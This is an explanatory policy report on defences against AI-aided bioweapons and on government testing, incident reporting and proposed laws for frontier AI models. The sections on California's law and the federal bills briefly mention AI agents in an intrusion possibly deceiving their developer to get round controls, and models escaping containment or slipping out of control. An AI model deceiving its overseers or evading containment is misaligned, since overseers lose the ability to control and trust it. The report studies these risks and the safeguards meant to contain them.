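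王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, collected experts' reactions to new US rules on synthetic DNA. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but thought some of its key wording was vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins was concerned about benchtop machines already in use, because the government encourages manufacturers to buy them back but doesn't require it. She also noted that people can modify organisms without ordering the relevant DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly.

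Screening was still voluntary in both the UK and the EU at the start of 2026. The UK government had published non-binding guidance in October 2024. The European Commission had included screening in a proposed biotechnology law, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation noted in January (ARI, 2026). EU governments and the European Parliament must approve the proposal before it becomes binding.

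*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that US rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty. A European supplier that wants to sell to federally funded American laboratories will have to meet the American standard, and may then apply it to all its customers. This could work well for large suppliers that export to the US, but suppliers that never sell there have no such incentive.

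### Bills that would cover everyone

Several bills in Congress deal with screening. The most comprehensive is the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741), which Republican Senator Tom Cotton and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced on 29 January. It would make screening compulsory for every company selling synthetic DNA to US customers. It would also set up audits and adversarial tests, which place suspicious orders to see whether a supplier catches them, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*.

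Mandatory screening faces unusually little opposition. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), published by the trade magazine Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News, called for it along with mandatory record-keeping. Life scientists, technologists, former White House officials, AI companies and some members of the synthesis consortium signed the letter in June. Large suppliers have a reason to agree, since a law would impose the same costs on competitors that currently avoid them.

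Even so, when Raj Panjabi, a former White House biosecurity official, wrote about the Senate bill in October, it had not moved since January. A bill with a similar aim, H.R. 10197, is before the House. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. A law would also be harder to undo than the November policy, which any later president can revise.

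### How well screening works

According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), researchers found in 2025 that screening software didn't reliably catch some sequences redesigned by AI tools, and they then repaired the gap. The repair resembles a software patch, and screening software is the only part of biological defence where something like patching is possible. But the repair has to reach every supplier, just as a patch has to reach every user.

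CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* argues that fixed lists of known threats won't be enough once designing new organisms becomes relatively easy, but says such design is still well beyond the most advanced AI systems. One alternative is to screen for what a sequence would do instead of what it resembles. This is much harder, because biologists often can't predict a sequence's function. Another is to mark AI-designed sequences so that suppliers can recognise their origin. Google DeepMind has shown that this is possible for proteins with SynthID Bio, a proof of concept described in NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*. The system would help only with designs from tools whose developers adopt it.

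Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation, has set targets for 2030: more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If the second target applies to those that screen, meeting both exactly would make 72% of suppliers reliable. The remaining 28% may be small companies that fill few orders, but an attacker turned away by one supplier could try another. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants to keep attackers from knowing which suppliers are weak. Reporting suspicious orders to the FBI matters too, because a failed order can start an investigation even if the attacker can order elsewhere.

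### Detecting an outbreak and slowing it

If prevention fails, the damage depends on how soon somebody notices the attack and what they can do to respond. Hospitals usually notice an outbreak when enough people are sick with something unusual. Wastewater monitoring can find a pathogen sooner, because infected people shed traces of it into the sewers, sometimes before they feel ill. *Metagenomic sequencing* reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for particular diseases, so it can detect a pathogen nobody expected.

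Suppose an outbreak doubles every ten days. If it is detected 30 days earlier, only an eighth as many people are infected when the response begins. If 1,000 people are infected then and a vaccine is ready 100 days later, the number infected will have doubled ten times by that time, to about a million. If masks, better ventilation and staying at home slow the doubling to every 20 days, the number will have doubled only five times, to about 32,000.

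These numbers are invented, and a real outbreak wouldn't grow so steadily, but they show why a fast vaccine isn't enough by itself. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, aims to have vaccines ready within 100 days of recognising a new threat. That would be very fast, but people would still need other protection during those 100 days and until manufacturers had made enough doses.

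Detection and response work whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate, and however skilled the attacker is. They help less against a toxin or a disease that doesn't spread between people, because many victims may have been exposed before anyone notices. Doctors who know what to look for can still treat victims sooner.

### OpenAI's biodefence plan

OpenAI's plan has five parts:

- give vetted defenders access to its biology models
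- speed up work on vaccines, treatments and other medical countermeasures
- build earlier warning systems
- improve diagnosis, preparation and response, including cleaner air and better masks
- measure how AI affects both risk and resilience

Rosalind Biodefense, which OpenAI launched in May, is its first practical step. Approved developers get free use of GPT-Rosalind for defensive work, and OpenAI separately gives access to selected US government and allied partners. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names several of the earliest users. Fourth Eon Biosecurity is building software that screens DNA by function. The US government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is working on medical countermeasures, and CEPI is working on vaccines, including for an Ebola outbreak at the time. OpenAI doesn't allow approved users to plan or carry out dangerous gain-of-function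 research.

These partners are sensible choices because they already have the laboratories and specialists to check the model's suggestions. AI can speed up reading the literature, analysing data and choosing vaccine candidates. It can do much less to shorten clinical trials, because doctors have to wait to see how volunteers respond. OpenAI had published no results from the programme when it launched, so how much time the model saves is still unknown.

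OpenAI asks much more of governments than it promises to do itself. It wants them to choose the most important threats, pay for the facilities that test AI's suggestions, support manufacturing that can expand in an emergency, and turn successful trials into permanent programmes. It also wants them to modernise procurement, which would help public health agencies buy useful tools quickly and make it easier for OpenAI to sell to them.

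The plan has no budget, targets or deadlines, whereas OpenAI has committed $1 billion to helping cyber defenders. The plan includes only a passing mention of better synthesis screening and no call for governments to require it, even though mandatory screening is the measure closest to becoming law and supporting it would cost OpenAI almost nothing.

### Three more proposals

The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience*, published by the Harvard research centre in August, covers far more than OpenAI's plan. It argues that the US can discourage attacks by making them less likely to succeed or spread. Many of its recommendations concern outbreaks of any origin:

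- a legal requirement for nationwide monitoring, with standards for how quickly it must detect a threat
- a fund that pays for monitoring over several years and releases emergency money automatically
- a reserve of private laboratories, computing power and factories that the government can call on in a crisis, modelled on an arrangement under which airlines lend aircraft
- permanent arrangements with major hospitals for starting clinical trials quickly

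The multiyear fund may be the most important of these. Governments tend to spend heavily during an epidemic and cut back when it ends, but monitoring systems have to keep running between epidemics to give warning of the next one.

The Belfer Center also wants the government to get much better at *attribution*, or working out whether an outbreak was deliberate and who caused it. A US intelligence research programme called FELIX has developed tools to find signs of genetic engineering, and the report recommends turning it into a permanent service. A government considering an attack has more reason to fear retaliation if investigators could trace the attack back to it, though attribution can't save people already infected.

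ScholarPeer's October article describes a different analysis, which the research organisation RAND published in August. RAND proposes nine defences in four groups: controlling access to dangerous information, making materials harder to get, detecting signs of misuse, and deterring attackers. Steph Guerra, the analysis's lead author, told Owens that most dangerous thresholds in AI biology "have not yet been crossed".

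RAND considered only attacks at least about ten times the scale of COVID-19, or 70 million or more deaths based on the pandemic's reported toll. Such an attack would be far harder to carry out than a smaller one that still met California's definition of a catastrophe. Focusing on attacks this large also makes stopping the release seem more urgent than coping afterwards. Monitoring and hospitals may be relatively more important for smaller attacks, which are probably more likely.

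RAND finds that the attackers who are easiest to stop are often the hardest to deter. Ideologically driven groups may not care about punishment, but they can struggle to get information and materials. A state can get both but has much more to lose. This is a problem for the title of the Belfer Center's paper, though not necessarily for its recommendations. Good wastewater monitoring may not deter someone who simply wants to kill people, but it would still reduce the number of deaths.

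Panjabi worries more about when to act. In Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, he recalls a night in 2023 when H5N1 had infected a father and killed his daughter in Cambodia. His team had already agreed that the trigger for an emergency response would be sustained spread between people. They checked data from nearby emergency rooms, found no unusual rise in cases and decided not to wake the president. He wants similar triggers for AI and biology, each paired with an action:

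- If someone without advanced training uses AI to solve a laboratory problem that used to need an expert's judgement, independent testers should examine models before release.
- If someone orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence or sends it to an automated laboratory, design tools should carry watermarks and tracing.
- If AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work, governments should expand screening at DNA suppliers, automated laboratories and makers of benchtop machines.

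Agreeing on triggers in advance is a good idea, because people under pressure can otherwise argue indefinitely about whether a warning sign is serious enough. But these triggers are much vaguer than the one in 2023. Readers could disagree about whether the cell-growing result in Active Site's trial already met the first condition. "Substantially" would need a numerical threshold, such as a doubling in the share of novices who finish a set of tasks, and detecting that would take a much larger trial than Active Site's.

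Some of the actions would also come too late. Without tracing, it may be unclear that a dangerous sequence came from an AI tool, so that trigger might never be met. Testing models before release and screening DNA orders are cheap compared with a pandemic, and it would be better to do both now. Triggers make more sense for expensive or disruptive steps, such as withdrawing a model or starting to make a vaccine before anyone is ill.

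The proposals agree on a lot, but that agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the same experts appear in several of them. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) lists Shankar Sundaram, who directs Livermore's work with OpenAI, as a contributing author of the Belfer report. Endy, who commented on the new US screening policy, was one of the report's advisers.

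### Which defences would stop whom

No one has measured how often these defences would stop a real attacker, so the ratings below are judgements based on what each kind of attacker lacks.

| Defence | Lone novice | Skilled group | State | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on closed models | Good | Partial | Weak | In use; AI companies pay |
| Vetted access to biology models | Good | Partial | Weak | In use on a small scale; AI companies pay |
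| Synthesis screening | Good where suppliers screen | Partial | Weak | Voluntary for many buyers; US rule being phased in; NIST's funding uncertain |
| Combining warning signs from companies and agencies | Good | Good | Partial | Some voluntary sharing; a permanent centre is only proposed |
| Early detection of outbreaks | Limits harm | Limits harm | Limits harm | Partly in place; the multiyear fund is only proposed |
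| Vaccines, masks and hospital capacity | Limits harm | Limits harm | Limits harm | Existing programmes; the emergency reserve is only proposed |
| Attribution and the threat of retaliation | Weak | Partial | Good | Research tools exist; a permanent service is only proposed |

A lone novice faces the most barriers. They need advice, which the best closed models will usually refuse to give, and materials, which a careful supplier won't sell them. They are also likely to make mistakes that somebody notices. The main weaknesses in these defences are open-weight models and suppliers that don't screen orders. A law requiring every supplier to screen orders would reduce the supplier problem.

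A skilled group is harder to stop because it looks like the legitimate users these systems serve. Screening can confirm that a laboratory is real, but not that everyone in it is honest. Combining information is more promising, and RAND recommends pooling warning signs from AI companies, DNA suppliers and agencies. This would add suppliers' records to the kind of exchange Hersman proposed. Pooling them could also put innocent scientists under suspicion, so investigators would need a way to clear them quickly.

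Refusing to help does little to stop a state, which can train its own models and make its own DNA. The fear of being identified, or the expectation that the attack would fail, might stop it. Attribution therefore deserves more attention than it gets in OpenAI's plan, which covers detecting and treating disease but barely mentions identifying the attacker.

Only detection and response help against every kind of attacker, and they are also useful against natural epidemics, which are certain to happen. Commenting on the new screening policy, Gronvall similarly called for more spending on vaccines and hospital preparation. Such spending is probably the best use of additional public money. Screening should still go ahead, because it is cheap and preventing an attack is better than containing one.

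Money and time are the main obstacles. The companies pay for their own safeguards, but NIST's new screening duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Many of the Belfer Center's recommendations need new laws or long-term budgets. RAND estimates that the hardest of its nine defences would take more than four years to build, so they would not be ready before the end of 2030 even if work began immediately. If open-weight models trail the frontier as closely in biology as AISI found in cybersecurity, the models available to attackers will improve several times over before those defences are finished.

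## Government testing, reporting duties and proposed laws

AI companies chose to adopt most of the model safeguards described so far, and a company can weaken them when it likes. Governments have four main tools for making developers more careful about catastrophic risk:

- testing before release, in which officials or outside experts look for dangerous abilities in a model
- published safety frameworks, in which a developer commits itself to capability thresholds and to safeguards at each one
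- incident reporting, which tells officials that something has gone wrong
- power to block a model, which can stop a release or take a model off the market

Only a power to block can stop a developer determined to go ahead. By December 2026 the US and the UK were testing models by agreement, and three US states had passed laws on frameworks and incident reporting. The EU had a general legal power to take a dangerous model off the market. The US government had no such general power, but it held back three models in June.

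### Testing by agreement

AISI, part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has no legal right to see a model before release. When Anthropic declined in September to hand over its latest model, AISI could not force it to. AISI can always test the public version of a model, but its safeguards prevent testers from seeing some of what the model can do.

The US testing centre, CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's page of that name describes it as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing, and it also works through voluntary agreements. MeriTalk reported that it made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, then renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to the law firm Davis Wright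 Tremaine (2026), its tests concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

Such tests can lead to quick repairs. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had fixed, within one business day, two security flaws that the US centre had found in ChatGPT Agent. Flaws like these are cheap to fix and embarrassing to leave. But if the testers decided that a whole model was too dangerous to release, holding it back could cost the developer a lot of money, and no federal law would penalise the developer for releasing it anyway.

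The centre's independence is also in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that its staff were reporting informally to a White House office. This may pressure testers to make a favoured company's model look safe or a disfavoured company's look dangerous. AISI also sits inside a government department, so the problem extends beyond the US. It is more serious in the US because the government is in an open dispute with Anthropic, whose models the centre tests.

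On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which adds a second federal test. Agencies develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the NSA decides which models are strong enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to select those partners. Nothing in the order may be read as creating compulsory licensing.

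The order's test covers only cyber abilities. A model that was excellent at virology but poor at hacking would not qualify as a covered frontier model, so federal testing for biological risk still depends on the centre's own agreements.

The same order required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Its job is to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm that they are real and help distribute patches. Project Glasswing's backlog built up at these steps, so the clearinghouse could be useful if it has enough staff.

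The White House finished the voluntary framework in August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Keeping the test itself secret is reasonable, since developers could otherwise train models to do well on it. But the government could publish the procedure, including what happens after a model fails and how a company can object, without revealing the test questions.

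### Did the government control the release of GPT-5.6 Sol?

In late June several outlets reported that the US government was deciding who could use OpenAI's new model. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), an Associated Press story, said the administration had approved the roughly 20 customers who would get it at first. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, cited a report that Altman had told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

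These reports seem to be right about the first customers, and OpenAI confirmed the arrangement. They don't show that the government had a legal power to license the model. It controlled access for a few weeks because OpenAI agreed to let it. The Associated Press described the restriction as a request from the administration. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026) linked the approvals to the June executive order, but the order makes participation voluntary, and the framework it called for was still unfinished. OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, and it released the model more widely in July.

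OpenAI had a good reason not to refuse, because two weeks earlier Anthropic had taken Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. A company that can't reliably tell foreign users from American ones has to cut off everyone, so the government can use export controls to block a model even though Congress didn't write them for that purpose.

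The evidence for using them in this case was disputed. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, had reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research on Fable. ABC News reported that he found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. The government didn't have to convince a court or an independent tester that he was wrong before it acted, and much of the argument over federal law is about whether it should have to.

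### What the state laws and the EU code require

California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier developers mainly through published frameworks and incident reports. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk" and lists cyber offence and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the risks that developers must always assess. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

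| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Any company that offers a model with systemic risk in the EU |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
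| Outside checks | None required | None required | Independent evaluation, with exceptions |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York has already opened registration for large developers, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is a similar law and also takes effect at the start of 2027. Its main addition is annual independent audits of large frontier developers, which begin in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls SB 315 the first state law to require them. Audits matter because a company can have a framework without following it.

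The fines differ even more than the deadlines. California can fine a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue at most $1 million per violation, or 0.005% of that revenue, while the EU can fine it up to $600 million. State fines therefore deter mostly through bad publicity, though a series of violations would cost more.

California's deadline also applies to fewer events than the term "critical safety incident" suggests. Under SB 53, such an incident generally requires a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred. The term also covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, so OpenAI probably had to report it only if the agents' behaviour met the deception condition. Google's three intrusions, which it kept quiet for about four months, look even less likely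 to qualify. The EU's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits such events better, if the model involved is on the EU market.

Under a rule requiring reports of every unauthorised intrusion, even those that hurt no one, other developers would have learned in May that their own tests might have the same fault.

### The federal bills

The main federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four colleagues, according to Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

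The bill grew out of a broader draft from June, the Great American AI Act. Under that draft, independent organisations would audit large developers twice a year and refer any imminent catastrophic risk to prosecutors, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, the bill makes the audits annual and sets a penalty of up to $10 million, with possible criminal charges, for defying an emergency order to suspend a model.

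The June draft would also have stopped states from regulating frontier models for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (2026) that overriding state laws would be a "generational mistake" because it would turn today's minimum standards into a maximum. The Institute for Law & AI thought Congress should reject the draft as written, but it also thought a version with narrower limits on states and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

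Anthropic told Congress in June not to block state rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, the Miami Herald reported. On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating among lawmakers. The table compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, using BillTrack50's summary for the Act and, for the draft, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026).

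| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates developers | Organisations with a federal licence | Organisations that register and certify themselves |
| Who can stop a model | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | A federal court, if the Commerce Department persuades it |
| When | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or loss of control |
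| State laws on frontier models | Overrides them | Overrides them, and also bars states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

Safety advocates objected most to the evaluators and the court. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argued that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. This is a serious problem because the developer would choose and pay the evaluator.

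Under the draft, the court would also not defer to the government or the evaluators, and it would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. He thought the bill would probably make blocking a dangerous model harder than it is under existing law. Hashim added that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators, so any improvement would need another act of Congress.

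Hashim thought the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. It would also allow only a court to suspend a model, so officials presumably couldn't have ordered Anthropic to take down Fable and Mythos at 90 minutes' notice, as they did in June. Anthropic would benefit from that rule, but without it a government could punish a critical company by threatening to shut down its main product on disputed evidence.

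The government might find it very hard to prove that a disaster is "imminent" when a model has dangerous abilities but nobody has misused it yet. Proof may come only once the harm has begun. A better compromise would let the Commerce Department suspend a model for a short time, perhaps two weeks, and require a court to approve any longer suspension.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics a few days after the leak. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he said that the draft turned ideas the company had promoted for months into legal language, that only a few congressional offices had received it, and that it left out some of what Anthropic wanted. Stanciuc reported that Cimino also called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The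 new wording could deal with that objection, but it wouldn't change who certifies the evaluators or how much the government has to prove in court.

Neither proposal is close to becoming law. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

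Trump also opposes federal legislation, Duball reported at the end of September in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. After a meeting at the White House, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI instead signed a joint commitment. They agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, allow independent assessments and have an independent board committee review progress. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but it has no means of enforcement.

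### If a model crosses its developer's own threshold

Suppose a US developer with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. Six weeks before the planned release, the company finds in testing that the model has crossed the cyber threshold in the company's safety framework. Nobody has been hurt, and the model has not left the company's computers.

- **California:** The developer must follow its published framework, so if it promised extra safeguards at this threshold, it has to add them. When it releases the model it must publish a summary of its risk assessment. It must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of catastrophic risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. It doesn't have to report the test result itself within 15 days, because crossing a threshold is not an incident.
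- **New York:** From January 2027 it will have similar duties. The 72-hour deadline is for incidents, so it wouldn't apply here either.
- **Illinois:** From 2028 an independent auditor will also examine the company once a year, which could be long after the release.
- **EU:** If the company plans to offer the model there, the AI Act requires it to assess and reduce the risk. If it has signed the code, it may go ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, and it must normally give the EU's AI Office a report on the model before release. The European Commission can demand information, test the model itself and, as a last resort, order the company to withdraw it.
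- **US government:** Nothing is compulsory. The company may ask whether its model counts as a covered frontier model and may offer up to 30 days' access.
- **UK:** Nothing is compulsory. The company may invite AISI to test the model.

OpenAI was in roughly this position with Astra in August. No federal law required it to tell the White House or delay, so a less careful company could have gone ahead with the release.

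The American state laws depend heavily on what the developer has promised. A vague framework is harder to enforce than a precise one, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep thresholds vague. A developer can also change its framework. In California it must publish a material change and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need the state's approval. Our hypothetical developer could raise its cyber threshold above the model's test results, explain why and keep its release date.

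A second gap is that California's definition of catastrophe seems to leave out cyberattacks directed by people. If the developer's threshold concerns help for human hackers, the law may not cover that risk at all.

The federal bills might not change the outcome either. The Commerce Secretary under the FRONTIER Act, or a court under Anthropic's draft, could still act only if the risk were imminent, and the company could argue that a model still on its own computers six weeks before launch poses no imminent risk. The FRONTIER Act's licensed auditors would probably make more difference, because they could notice if a company moved a threshold just before a launch.

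If the model had crossed a biological threshold instead, the state and EU duties would be much the same. The executive order would offer even less, because its classified test doesn't cover biology.

### Agreements across borders

The US, the UK and China have all acknowledged these two threats. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, they, the EU and 25 other countries said they were especially concerned about risks from frontier AI in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology, but the declaration created no duties. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from September 2025, also warns about cyberattacks and about AI spreading knowledge of biological and chemical weapons. It is guidance, not law.

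Allies cooperate more closely on testing. In April 2024 the US and UK institutes agreed to work together, and later that year they jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They also belong to an international network of government testing bodies that includes the EU and Japan, but not China. When a developer lets both institutes test a model, each can check the other's results, which is more useful now that one of them may be under political pressure.

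The Biological Weapons Convention already binds the US, the UK and China, and it applies whether or not a country uses AI. Its great weakness is that it has no inspectors. Countries spent years negotiating an inspection system, which the US rejected in 2001. In September 2025 Trump told the United Nations that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. AI might help analyse records or samples, but somebody would still need permission to visit laboratories and collect them.

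Experts from 20 governments, including the US, China and Russia, agreed in 2015 that states should not use cyberattacks to damage one another's critical infrastructure in peacetime. That norm is voluntary, and neither it nor the Biological Weapons Convention sets out when a company should hold back a model.

An agreement on releases would be harder to reach, partly because the US accuses Chinese companies of copying its models. It would also have to cover open-weight models, and the two that AISI tested, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both come from Chinese companies. If the US blocked a model for a year and open-weight models stayed 4 to 7 months behind, attackers could download something similar at least five months before the block ended. Open-weight models might fall further behind, since rivals can't train on the answers of an unreleased model.

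Open-weight models are the easiest to test, because AISI and its US counterpart can download them without asking anyone. But by then everyone else can download them too. The EU's AI Act covers open-weight models with systemic risk, and the Commission could order a developer to stop offering one in Europe, but it couldn't recall the copies already on people's computers. To prevent misuse of an open-weight model, a government has to act before the developer publishes the weights, and the government of the developer's own country is best placed to do that.
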